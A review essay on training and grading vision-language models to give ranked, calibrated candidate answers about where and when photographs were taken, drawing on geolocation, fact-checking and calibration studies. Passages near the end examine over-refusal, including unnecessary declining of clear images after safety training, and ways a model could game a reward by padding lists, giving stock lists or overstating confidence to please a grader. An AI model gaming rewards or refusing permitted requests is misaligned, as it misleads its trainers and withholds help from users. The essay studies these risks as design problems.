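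COVE matches images without using labels. It converts each image into a list of numbers with the vision model CLIP and accepts a web image as a match if the similarity of the two lists is above 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. This worked well on news photographs, where only one mistake in a sample of 200 cases came from a false match. But for Wikipedia pictures of things other than people, the threshold was only 0.7. Irrelevant Wikipedia entries caused a third of COVE's mistakes on the fact-checked photographs and none on the news photographs, which are mostly from Western countries. How well a threshold excludes similar pictures can therefore depend on the collection.

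### Matching features that prove little

Even a careful comparison can go wrong if it only counts what two pictures have in common. Abu Lehyeh and colleagues call this the discriminability problem, and they describe a case in which a model accepted the wrong satellite image for a street panorama. Both pictures showed a multi-lane road, a junction, parked cars and a mixture of shops and homes, but most commercial blocks in the city have those features too.

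By Bayes' rule, such a match is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true block certainly has a feature and 80% of other blocks also have it. Finding the feature on a block multiplies the odds that it is the true one by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Four independent features of this kind multiply the odds by about 2.4. A single shop sign that appears on one block in 200 multiplies them by 200.

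The panorama contained a clue of that stronger kind, a Marathon petrol station with a blue and white canopy. The model's explanation listed the petrol station as common to both descriptions, but it wasn't in the description of the satellite image. This error concerned the feature that could have ruled the candidate out. The model also accepted the match even though its explanation listed a flat-roofed building and a row of trees as unconfirmed by the panorama. A reader with both descriptions could have caught the mistake, which is an advantage over a bare similarity score.

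The same study measured the problem on a larger scale. The word "building" appeared in more than 90% of the descriptions. The best method for using a description to pick the right satellite image from all 9,826 pairs succeeded 0.39% of the time. Given only the true image and its nine nearest neighbours, the VLM chose correctly 21% of the time, against 10% by chance. A simple method that gives extra weight to rare words scored 20%.

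*AcrossPlace* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests how much harder recognition gets as the number of possible places grows. A VLM described street photographs, and each description was used to search for a different photograph of the same place. With the same 500 queries, a trained model ranked the right place first 14.7% of the time among 500 places, but 2.9% of the time among 8,425. The errors included confusing similar facades, vegetation and entrances.

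Larger collections of places contain more look-alikes. If one wrong place in a thousand were indistinguishable from the right one, a collection of 500 places would contain about 0.5 look-alikes on average. A model choosing at random among the right place and its look-alikes would be right about 79% of the time. With 8,425 places, there would be about eight look-alikes, and the model would be right about 12% of the time. The web contains far more places than that, so being the closest match on the web is weak evidence by itself. A model needs rarer details to confirm a match from a web search than one from a list of ten streets.

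Li and colleagues also compared recognising a picture with recognising a place. In a set of 1,349 places, the model ranked the right one first 19.7% of the time when the collection contained the photograph that had been described, but only 12.3% of the time when it instead contained another photograph of each place, typically taken about four years apart from the first. A benchmark that includes copies of the described photographs among its answers would therefore overstate how well a model can recognise a place from a new angle.

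### When there is no copy to find

Reverse search returned no web pages for 172 of the 624 fact-checked photographs. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tried to determine where and when such photographs were taken by using 88,859 news articles, nearly all from *The New York Times* and the rest from *The Guardian*.

A language model first wrote up to five captions per article describing photographs that could plausibly illustrate it. NewsRECON finds the articles whose captions best fit the picture and reorders them by how well their locations fit. For dates, it also groups articles that share a location and fall within a short period, then ranks the groups. It uses the top article's location and publication date as its prediction.

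The researchers removed articles that contained the test photographs, so the system can't find a copy. At best it finds a report of the same event, and sometimes only a report from the same place. On a test set of *New York Times* photographs, the top article had the right location 30.0% of the time and the exact date 3.2% of the time. We would expect this gap if the system mostly matches scenes, since a scene contains more evidence of where a photograph was taken than of when.

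Giving the top three articles to the VLM Qwen2.5-VL raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 35.5% on locations and from 3.2% to 4.8% on exact dates. On the 172 pictures without search results, the kind that take fact-checkers the most time, Qwen2.5-VL with these articles beat COVE by more than 8 points out of 100 on a joint score for date and place.

The articles also caused errors. In a random sample of 50 photographs, they corrected five wrong locations but made six correct ones wrong. They helped on balance across the full test set, but the model clearly can't filter out misleading ones reliably. Tonglet and colleagues suggest that future systems should resolve conflicts between the articles and the picture directly.

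They also tried representing each article by its photograph instead of the captions. Recall among the top 100 results was 29.5% with photographs and 43.7% with captions. They suspect that pictures contain more misleading cues, such as a flag that appears in both photographs and suggests the right country but the wrong event. This fits the results from EVID-Bench, where words are good for finding candidate events and pictures are better for checking them.

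### Many pages, one source

A page that copies its caption from another page adds no further evidence about where the photograph was taken. Suppose a caption that names Jakarta is three times as likely if the photograph shows Jakarta as if it doesn't. Five pages that each arrived at that caption independently would move even odds to 243 to 1, but if four of the pages copied the fifth, the odds would be only 3 to 1.

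SAFE-MR puts reports that come from the same original source into one provenance group and measures agreement between groups instead of between pages. It also assesses separately whether the caption is true and whether the retrieved evidence is enough to decide, instead of combining them in a single confidence figure. The system gives a verdict on a caption only if it rates the evidence as sufficient and its uncertainty is low, and otherwise it abstains.

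To teach the second judgement, Ni trained the system on sets of evidence with parts removed. Write $s(E)$ for the system's estimate that the full evidence is sufficient, and $s(E^-)$ for its estimate after the decisive parts are gone. The penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.2 - s(E) + s(E^-)\bigr)$$

which is zero only if the estimate falls by at least 0.2. Ni applies it only when no other decisive evidence remains. Deleting one of two pages that each settle the question shouldn't make the system hesitate, and neither should a weak repost that contradicts a reliable archive.

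In the flood example, the system at first has only the news report about City A. It should list flooding as visible and the place and date as unverified, and abstain. When the Japanese record arrives, it should reject the caption. Ni constructed this example to show how SAFE-MR should behave, and it isn't output from the trained system. A fuller first reply could add that a copy of the photograph from before 2025 would rule out that year, and that comparing the rooftops with satellite images of City A would settle whether the place is right.

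Ni ranked 5,400 sets of evidence by the system's confidence and let it answer the top 80%. It made errors on 8.5% of these, compared with 13.8% when the ranking used an ordinary classifier's confidence. The system also recognised 85% of the cases with insufficient evidence. Without training on sufficiency, it recognised only 69%, but its score for judging captions barely changed (77.2 instead of 78.5). A model can therefore get much better at recognising insufficient evidence without getting much better at answering.

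The evidence for grouping copied pages is weaker, because Ni didn't test it separately. Removing all the features that describe a source's reliability, including its independence and dates, lowered the share of insufficient cases recognised from 85% to 78%. People also sometimes disagreed about what counts as enough evidence, and two annotators gave the same answer for 82% of the sets that both reviewed.

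### What happens to the losing candidates

Some of these systems already form candidates and then test them. The EVID-Bench agent starts with a hypothesis about what the unaltered footage showed, searches for it, and revises its query when a video doesn't fit. AgentFact searches again if its confidence is low on a scale from 1 to 5. Both systems give the user a final explanation, but not a ranked list of the origins they considered and rejected.

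COVE gives one value for each item, but it also reports items that nobody asked about, and these helped people judge new captions. Six students judged 90 new captions for 30 pictures, half of them with COVE's context and half with explanations from SNIFFER, a system that only points out what is wrong with an old caption. COVE's context raised accuracy from 34% to 86%, and SNIFFER's explanations raised it from 39% to 60%. The researchers chose pictures for which COVE had filled in at least six of its seven items, so the study doesn't show how people would handle a doubtful context.

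NewsRECON comes closest to preserving alternative answers, because it ranks the articles it finds. The right location was in the first article for 30.0% of the *New York Times* photographs and in at least one of the first five for 42.5%. For exact dates, the figures were 3.2% and 9.6%. Some of that improvement comes from having five tries, but a journalist could check five places in an afternoon. When Qwen2.5-VL turns the articles into an answer, it returns only one place and one date.

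## Training experiments on candidate lists, confidence and abstention

A language model can learn to include its second and third choices in its answer. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that reads only text, to give exactly three different answers to each question. They used two versions of the Multi-Answer reward, one that scores only whether the answers are correct and one that also scores the model's confidence in each. They tested the model on three kinds of question. In DDXPlus, it reads a patient's symptoms and history and names conditions that belong in the differential diagnosis. In a modified version of HotPotQA, it answers a trivia question that depends on two paragraphs, one or both of which the researchers have removed. In MBPP, it writes short programs.

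### Three diagnoses at once

The table gives the results on diagnosis. A model trained to give one answer can still produce three if the researchers sample it three times or ask it for a list.

| Training, and how the model gave three diagnoses | Correct diagnoses per patient | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% |
| One answer, then asked for a list | 0.67 | 42% |
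| Three answers | 0.79 | 42% |
| One answer with confidence, sampled three times | 0.65 | 55% |
| One answer with confidence, then asked for a list | 0.49 | 32% |
| Three answers with confidences | 0.77 | 43% |

The 0.62 evidently counts a repeated diagnosis only once, since otherwise three samples that are each right half the time would average 1.5. The single-answer model often gives the same diagnosis again, so its two extra samples add only 0.12 correct diagnoses to the first, compared with 0.37 for the second and third entries on a trained list. In a larger comparison, 30 samples from the single-answer model contained about four different diagnoses, while ten lists of three contained about eight.

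The drawback is a worse first answer, which was right for 42% of patients instead of 50%. Asking for a list seems to be enough to cause this, since the single-answer model also fell to 42% when it had to write a list. The reward without confidences is the same whether the right diagnosis comes first or third, so nothing in training encourages the model to put its best guess first. A trainer could add a bonus, which the experiments didn't include, for getting the highest-confidence answer right. This would still favour honest probabilities, because the model would do best by giving its highest confidence to the answer it considers most likely.

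This gives an editor who will print a single place eight more wrong answers per hundred, but it gives an investigator who can check three places more correct leads.

List training doesn't always lower first-answer accuracy. On the programming tasks, the first answer was correct 49% of the time after list training and 29% after single-answer training, and producing three programs took less than half as much text. On the trivia questions, in the versions with confidences, list training raised first-answer accuracy from 17% to 19% and the average number of correct answers among the three from 0.22 to 0.27.

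The trivia questions are closer to the photograph task than DDXPlus is, because each has only one correct answer, and a photograph can't have been taken in both Galicia and Portugal. DDXPlus counts any condition in the reference differential as correct. For one patient who was coughing up blood, the reference contained nine conditions. The trained model answered pulmonary embolism at 45%, pneumonia at 35% and tuberculosis at 20%. Pulmonary embolism was not in the reference, but pneumonia and tuberculosis were, so this list scored two correct answers.

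### What the confidences add up to

Puri and colleagues also tested the calibration of the whole list. They sorted the lists into ten bands by the combined confidence that at least one answer was right, compared that confidence with how often one was, and averaged the gaps. On diagnosis, the average gap was 13 percentage points without the confidence reward and 2 with it. On the trivia questions, it was 47 points without the reward and 44 with it.

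The model did poorly on trivia because it tends to make its confidences add up to 1. The correct answer was on its list only 27% of the time. If the 44-point error was all overconfidence, its total confidence in the three answers averaged about 71%, leaving 29% for "none of these" when the right share was 73%. This tendency matters less for diagnosis, where several answers can be right at once and their probabilities can properly add up to 1 or more. The 2-point error there is therefore weak evidence that a model trained this way would leave enough probability for unlisted places.

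In principle, the reward should have corrected the habit, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's sampled answers, and those nearly always had totals close to 1. Puri and colleagues leave better exploration to future work.

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) trained models to divide 100% probability among all the answers they consider possible. When a question has no fixed choices, these answers include "None of the above". They based the reward on RLCR and gave a score of −1 whenever the probabilities didn't add up to 1. The table shows results for the text model Qwen3-4B on questions without fixed choices, which include diagnoses from medical case reports.

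| Answer format in training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and its confidence | 33% | 25 points |
| Two answers with confidences | 34% | 15 points |
| Full distribution with "None of the above" | 34% | 9 points |

In a separate test without any training, removing "None of the above" raised the calibration error from 33 to 50 points for Qwen3-4B and from 10 to 13 for GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can't list every possibility, so forcing the listed answers to add up to 100% inflates their probabilities. They measured only the top answer's confidence, so their results don't show whether the probabilities for the lower-ranked answers or "None of the above" were right.

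In their single-answer experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the text model Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA questions, some with paragraphs missing. Ordinary right-or-wrong training gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 37 points, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 3 points. Calibration carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the error was 46 points with ordinary training and 21 with RLCR. RLCR still did better than the untrained model (40 points), but a stated confidence of 70% is of little use if it is typically off by 21 points. A VLM that learned calibration on street scenes might do just as badly on holiday photos.

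The reward mattered more than the instructions. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence only reduced the HotPotQA error from 37 points to 34.

### Marking the description and the judgement separately

A VLM can be overconfident because it misread the picture, or because it read the picture correctly and drew too strong a conclusion. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) scored them separately in *HumblePRM*. Their model first describes the image, then judges whether the description is enough to act on, and then replies. A smaller model, called a process reward model, scores the description, the judgement and the reply.

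Other models wrote 3,000 worked examples to train the marker. Half were sound, a quarter had a wrong description, and a quarter had a wrong judgement. In one example, a user asks which baseball team is playing. The description falsely states that the uniforms are too blurred to read, and the judgement is that nobody could name the team. The marker is trained to mark the description wrong and the judgement right, given that description. In another example, the description correctly reports a smashed shop window and a sign reading "Forced Entry", but the judgement, that the user is probably a glass technician, is wrong.

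For comparison, they trained a second marker on the same examples but gave it labels only for the outcome. Then they used each marker to train two VLMs.

| VLM and training | Clear images | Ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, original | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Outcome marked | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Each step marked | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, original | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| Outcome marked | 62.6% | 55.4% |
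| Each step marked | 63.2% | 63.6% |

On the 931 ambiguous cases, a reply counts as correct only if the model declines because the image is ambiguous. Helping counts as wrong, and so does refusing because the scene looks dangerous. Marking the steps helped both models on ambiguous images but made little difference on clear ones.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second analysis with different grading instructions, Qwen declined 22% of the ambiguous cases before training, 73% after outcome marking and 91% after step marking. Outcome marking more than tripled the rate in this analysis but made no difference in the first, while step marking produced the highest rate in both. GPT-5.4 graded all the replies and was also one of three models that had to agree that an image was ambiguous. Reddy and colleagues didn't have people check these labels.

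The second analysis also measured how often Qwen unnecessarily declined clear, safe images. It declined 0.3% of them before training, 4.8% after step marking and 11.7% after outcome marking. Step marking, the better-aimed reward, produced more doubt than outcome marking when doubt was warranted, while causing fewer unnecessary refusals.

HumblePRM is designed for abstention in safety cases. The researchers call an image ambiguous when it fits both a harmless reading and a dangerous one, and the training prompts ask for advice that would do harm if the dangerous reading were true. Declining is sensible when a user asks how to store some unlabelled capsules, but a ranked list would be more useful for a road that could be in Galicia or northern Portugal. Fine-tuning on *SpatialUncertain* had a similar limitation, since it replaced misled answers mostly with abstentions. The separate marks are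 the part of HumblePRM worth borrowing.

Calibration training alone may not connect a model's confidence to its reasons. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examines a VLM before and after training that calibrates its confidence in what it sees separately from its confidence in its reasoning. When the researchers varied parts of the written reasoning, the visual confidence stayed nearly the same in about 64–73% of cases before training and 70–79% afterwards. Training can therefore make a confidence score more accurate on average while making it depend even less on the clues written alongside it.

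### Geolocation training that ends in one place

Researchers have trained VLMs on photographs and locations with reinforcement learning several times, and the rewards all favour a single final place.

The clearest case of a reward that discourages candidate lists is Geo-R, which Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, trained to name a country, region and city before giving coordinates. Its distance reward falls from 1 for an exact hit to 0.5 at 750 km, 0.2 at 2,500 km and 0 at 20,000 km. An answer receives this reward only if it contains exactly one pair of coordinates in the required format. A single correctly formatted guess 10,000 km away earns about 0.11, while an answer with two pairs of coordinates earns nothing, even if one is exactly right. The paper lists "multiple ambiguous candidates" among the formatting faults that this rule is meant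 to prevent.

The reward does make the guessed location more accurate. For a small version of Geo-R, reinforcement learning on 200,000 difficult photographs raised the share of guesses within 25 km from 31.7% to 36.3%. These photographs were taken at least 200 km from the places that an untrained model already located well, and many were visually ambiguous. Wu and colleagues had earlier used difficult photographs for ordinary fine-tuning and got worse results than with random ones. They suggest that this was partly because such training treats every label as equally reliable and doesn't model uncertainty. Their reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to express uncertainty either.

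GLOBE (Li, Zhou and colleagues, *Recognition through Reasoning*, 2025) comes closer in name because one of its three rewards is for localizability. A classifier estimates the probability that an image contains enough evidence to locate it, and this estimate is the reward. The other two are for naming visible things and for getting the country and city right.

As defined in the paper, the localizability reward should have no effect. The training method samples several answers to the same image and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The localizability estimate depends only on the image, so it is the same for every answer and cancels out. Yet the model trained with all three rewards named the right city for 53.2% of test images, compared with 50.5% for a version without the localizability reward. Either the code differs from the formula, or results vary by a few points from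 one training run to the next. Either way, the formula doesn't reward the model for reporting that a photograph fits several places. The researchers had also removed images that seemed impossible to locate from the training data, so GLOBE had little chance to learn about them.

GLOBE's visual grounding reward measures only the share of things named in the reasoning that appear in the image or in a reference explanation. This helps discourage the model from inventing signposts, but reasoning that mentions only a blue sky would get full credit, even though a blue sky does little to narrow down the location.

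Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, rewarded a model for recognising which photographs need longer reasoning. To label the photographs, they ran two older systems on each one, one that relies on reasoning and one that looks up similar pictures. They labelled a photograph as needing longer reasoning if the reasoning system's guess was much further off than the lookup system's. The model received a reward of 1 for predicting the label correctly and 0 otherwise. Removing this reward lowered the share of guesses within 200 km from 62.6% to 60.5%.

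This label measures how two particular systems performed, not how ambiguous the photograph is. If both systems did equally badly, the photograph is labelled as needing only ordinary reasoning. That may save computing time, but it gives a featureless beach the same label as an easy landmark. In the second stage of training, the model gets no reward if it names the wrong country, even if it seriously considered the right one in its reasoning.

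Another kind of training teaches the model to reject similar-looking places. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM a street panorama and five satellite images from the same area, and asked which image showed the same spot. The wrong images share the local climate and building styles, so general resemblance doesn't help. The original model chose correctly 19% of the time, which is about chance. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised this to 23%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82%.

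The skill also seems to carry over to ordinary geolocation. The reinforcement learning had only rewarded matching images, but the trained model placed 87% of GLOBE's photographs within 750 km of their true locations, compared with 75% for the original model. The model picked only one image in training and gave only one location in the test.

Searches of preprints found no experiment that trains a VLM to say where or when a photograph was taken by ranking possible places or dates and giving a probability for each. A company may have trained such a model without publishing it. Two published systems come close. The agent in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) starts with up to three places, each with a confidence, reasons and proposed checks, and lowers the confidence when clues conflict. Schneider and Bell produce calibrated date ranges with separate regression models that use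 a VLM's image features, but the VLM itself doesn't write an answer.

### A design that combines the pieces

The proposal below combines a list reward like that of Puri and colleagues, HumblePRM's separate marks and the hard look-alikes from the satellite experiment.

The experiments would mainly use matched pairs of photographs. A trainer takes road scenes with known locations and makes a second version of each, editing out the clue that distinguishes the location, such as the flat, wide signposts in a Galician scene. Both versions keep the true location as their label. The model receives them separately and gives a ranked list of candidate locations with confidences. The reward adds up the candidates' scores, as in the summed version of the Multi-Answer reward, and subtracts 0.01 for each entry.

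The trainer can teach the model the right probabilities for an edited picture without knowing them, as long as there are many photographs, each labelled with its one true location. Suppose the model can't tell 1,000 edited scenes apart, and 450 are from Galicia, 450 from northern Portugal and 100 from elsewhere. Ignoring the small penalty per entry, a model that always answers "Galicia 45%, northern Portugal 45%" gains 0.495 points on each of the 900 scenes from those regions and loses 0.405 on each of the others, for a total of 405 points. A model that always answers "Galicia 100%" gains a point on 450 scenes and loses one on 550, for a total of −100. The second model scores higher on a single Galician photograph, but the first scores higher over the whole set.

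This also means that nobody has to decide how uncertain the model should be about an edited picture. If the trainer removes the signposts but overlooks a distinctive kerb that the model can use, the model should stay confident, and it will receive a higher reward for doing so.

However, the model also learns from the labels how common each place is in the training set. If the trainer edits only Galician scenes, the model will learn that a road without signposts is in Galicia. The pairs therefore need to include scenes from Portugal and elsewhere, in roughly the proportions that users will send. Each photograph should also appear only a few times in training, or the model can memorise its location and answer the edited version with a certainty that won't carry over to new pictures.

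Some versions of the training method divide the rewards for each question by how much they vary, which makes a large penalty for overconfidence count for little more than a small one. This matters because a proper scoring rule depends on the sizes of the penalties. Puri and colleagues, Damani and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all left out this division.

### Search results and the share for everything else

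The model would also receive search results for some photographs. The trainer could present the same photograph once with a genuine copy and once with a look-alike, each with a detailed caption. The model's confidence in the captioned place should rise sharply only with the genuine copy. If it adopts the look-alike's caption at 95%, it loses about 0.9 points. Other sets of results could contain nothing useful, or a recent copy with a false caption and an older copy with a true one, so that the model can't score well by always accepting the caption on the first copy.

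If the "none of these" share earns credit like another candidate whenever the truth isn't on the list, the model can list three absurd places, put 100% on "none of these" and be right every time. Even a Brier penalty on that share, without any credit, can favor useless lists. Suppose the best candidate has a 40% chance of being correct and the model lists only that one, at 40%. It earns 0.16 for the candidate on average but loses 0.24 on the 60% assigned to "none of these", for a total of −0.08. Listing an impossible place at 0%, with 100% on "none of these", gets a higher score of 0.

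It is safer not to score the unassigned share, since honest confidences for the candidates already leave the right amount unassigned. The trivia results suggest that the model may still never try leaving a large share unassigned. Before reinforcement learning, the trainer could fine-tune the model on example lists that leave anywhere from 2% to 80% unassigned, so that it already varies the share when reinforcement learning begins.

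### Checking the clues

The matched pairs would also help with explanations, because the trainer knows at least one clue that matters. The model should cite the signposts as evidence for Galicia when they are in the picture. When they aren't, it should say that a signpost would help, without claiming to see one. As in HumblePRM, a marker could score separately whether each cited clue is visible and whether it favours the candidate the model cites it for. A blue sky, for example, would score well only on visibility.

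These scores shouldn't depend on the stated probabilities, so that adding them to the reward leaves honest probabilities as the model's best choice for any given list. If the marker gives more credit to explanations that sound decisive, the model will gain by overstating its confidence.

The trainer would still have to test whether the clues affect the answer. If the model cites a signpost as its main reason for Galicia, removing the signpost should lower Galicia's probability. If the probability stays the same, either the model is relying on other evidence or its explanation has no bearing on its answer. Removing the other visible clues one at a time would help to distinguish these cases.

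### How the training could go wrong

The most predictable failure is that the model pads its list with extra candidates. A penalty per candidate or a fixed list length limits this, but the penalty also discourages the model from mentioning an unlikely place that would matter a great deal to the user if it were correct.

Stock lists would be harder to notice. The model might learn to answer "Spain 45%, Portugal 35%, Italy 20%" for every photograph with white walls and red roofs. If those are the true proportions, the answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't use the signposts. An answer that used them would score higher. But if the model gives the same stock list every time it tries a photograph, all its answers get the same reward and training doesn't push it toward a better one. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when their model's answers to easy photographs all scored alike.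 The matched pairs would expose a stock list, because it would stay the same when the signposts disappeared.

The model might also become doubtful about easy photographs. Suppose that with the signposts visible, the well-calibrated answer is Galicia at 84% and northern Portugal at 6%. That answer earns about 0.71 points on average, while giving both regions 45% earns about 0.41. The reward therefore discourages unwarranted doubt, provided that the model can read the signposts. If it can't, it will treat edited and unedited scenes alike and learn a single level of doubt for both, which will be higher the more edited scenes the training set contains.

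Editing can also cause false doubt if it leaves a smudge where the signpost used to be, because the model might learn to answer 45% each whenever a photo contains a smudge. To prevent this, the trainer could make similar edits to patches of sky or grass, which shouldn't change the answer.

A model that gains a lot on edited scenes and loses a little on ordinary ones can score better overall, even though most users will send ordinary photographs. The trainer should therefore separately check the accuracy and confidence of the first answer on unedited photographs that the original model already placed correctly. For these photographs, the best list will usually have one entry.

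## Grading the answer for usefulness, vagueness and withholding

A model that has learned to express doubt can still give useless answers. "It is difficult to say where this was taken" doesn't help the user because it is true of almost any photograph. An uncertain answer is useful if it rules out some places or dates, ranks those that remain, or tells the user what to check.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes two replies to a user who asks why one company wants to acquire another. OpenAI approves of a reply that gives the reported reason, adds another possible reason, and points out that neither company has confirmed anything. It marks answering that "it's all just speculation at this point" as a violation. Both replies leave the reason uncertain, but the approved one separates what people have reported from what is only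 possible.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, call an answer trivial if somebody could produce it from the question alone, such as "Earth" for where a person was born. Similarly, a hedge about a photograph is empty if it still fits when a different photograph is swapped in. "Somewhere in southern Europe" has some content because it doesn't fit a street in Nairobi, whereas "The angle makes it hard to be certain" could fit a photograph of either place. A trainer could automate a rough version of this check by having a text-only model write hedges without the photograph, much as *GeoRC* used a model without access to the image as a control.

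A hedge can pass this check and still be false. "This can't be Portugal" rules something out but may be wrong, so a grader still has to score the probabilities. A hedge can also be unnecessary. OpenAI slightly faults a correct reply for opening with "If I remember correctly" when the model can reliably recall the answer.

### Marking answers at several levels of detail

Yona and colleagues built a test, GRANOLA QA, that gives credit for correct answers at different levels of granularity. Each question has an ordered list of correct answers. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level, and a separate score measures how informative it is:

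$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the finest level that the answer matches, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the credit falls. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea earns 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.

A language model wrote the coarser answers for 12,452 questions, using short descriptions from the database Wikidata. The researchers checked 124 of the questions by hand and found no false answers, though some answers were trivial or no coarser than the one before it.

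They also tested Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way of getting coarser answers. The model answers the same question several times, and a second step produces the most specific answer consistent with all the replies. For example, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958 for one man's birth. The combined answer would be "1958", which is correct.

The language model PaLM 2-M got 50% of the questions wrong with ordinary decoding, and between 35% and 37% wrong when it either could say "I don't know" or used DRAG. It declined about 20% of the questions when it could say "I don't know", but only 7% with DRAG, which gave correct but coarser answers to another 20%. So the model often had partial knowledge that it couldn't have shown if it had to either answer specifically or decline.

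Yona and colleagues acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, someone who sees a Russian-sounding name can guess "Russia" without knowing anything about the person. The comparison in bits partly addresses this problem because it measures how much an answer improves on the starting probabilities.

Photographs raise another difficulty, because the places that fit may not share a convenient name. Suppose a model gives Galicia 45% and northern Portugal 45%, and puts Spain as a whole at 53% and Europe at 99%. The expected informativeness of each single answer is its probability multiplied by the credit for its level:

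| Answer | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Galicia | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Spain | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Europe | 0.66 | 0.36 |

Below a $\lambda$ of about 0.39, the best answer is "Europe", and above it the best answer is one of the two regions alone. No value of $\lambda$ makes naming both the best answer. DRAG has the same problem. If half the replies name Galicia and half name northern Portugal, the most specific statement consistent with all of them is something like "the Iberian peninsula", which again includes Madrid and Seville.

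Granularity marking is therefore good for deciding how specific to be about one candidate, such as whether to name a town in Galicia or only the region, but it can't replace the list of candidates.

### When several answers are correct

DRAG relies on disagreement between repeated answers, which researchers also use to estimate a model's confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows how this method fails when a question has more than one correct answer. In the paper's example, a model asked 20 times to name an over-the-counter headache drug is right 18 times, answering acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. Because the correct answers differ, the estimated confidence falls to 0.3.

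They built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each and tested 15 ways of estimating confidence. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from agreement between replies | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Stated confidence, one answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
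| Stated confidence, several candidates listed | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |

The model answered more questions correctly as the number of correct answers per question grew, but every confidence measure in the table fell. Agreement between replies was close to accuracy when there was one correct answer and far too low when there were six. Agreement fell more for larger models, by 15 points for the 70B model and 6 points for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates between them. They correct for this by adding up the probabilities of the model's likely answers.

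A photograph has only one true origin, so an answer that gives Galicia and northern Portugal 45% each reflects real doubt about which is correct. Together, the two figures give a 90% probability that the photograph was taken in one of those regions, but the probability for each region is still 45%.

Several descriptions of a photograph's origin can be correct at once. If four of a model's answers name Galicia, three name Spain and three name Santiago de Compostela, counting identical answers gives only 40% agreement, even though all ten may be right. The grader has to check which answers are compatible before treating differences between them as a sign of uncertainty.

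### Percentages, words and questions

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When to hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. With invented scores of 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 for the five outcomes, hedging has a higher expected score than answering confidently when the answer is less than about 88% likely to be right, and a higher expected score than not answering when it is more than about 38% likely to be right.

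At 45% confidence, the model should therefore say "I think this is Galicia". That is better than stating it as fact, but it still omits Portugal, because the ranking treats the reply as a single answer that is right or wrong. The ranking does place a hedged correct answer above no answer, whereas Columbia Journalism Review counted chatbots' hedging of correct answers as a weakness.

The 2025 Spec conflicts more directly with differential answers over the use of percentages. By default, OpenAI tells its models to express doubt in words such as "I think" or "It might be" and to avoid percentages unless someone, such as a newsroom, asks for them.

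Words suit conversation, and "about equally likely" describes two 45% candidates well. But one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, and a proper scoring rule can't score a word until somebody assigns it a number. A trainer could have the model record its probabilities separately, write the reply in words, and then ask readers what probabilities they inferred. For example, the model might give Galicia and northern Portugal 45% each, while readers of "probably Galicia, possibly Portugal" infer 70% and 20%. If both leave 10% for a single "elsewhere" option, the expected Brier score (where higher is better) is 0.415 for the model's own figures and 0.29 for the readers', a loss of 0.125 due to the wording.

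The same kind of test could show how many places the model should list. A fourth candidate helps an investigator who can check four places, but it may distract a reader from the two that matter. If readers assign less accurate probabilities when the reply includes a fourth place, the model should leave it out of the main answer and offer it on request.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean that the model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, and the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

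In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two editions of the Spec similar in philosophy and practice. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. According to his summary of the new edition, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can and seek clarification as needed.

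The 2025 edition gives several examples of when to ask a clarifying question. If a user wants to know about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, answer, and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user sends a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name on the label. OpenAI marks both "I can't answer that" and a guess of ibuprofen as violations. In general, the model should attempt an answer and ask its question at the same time, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

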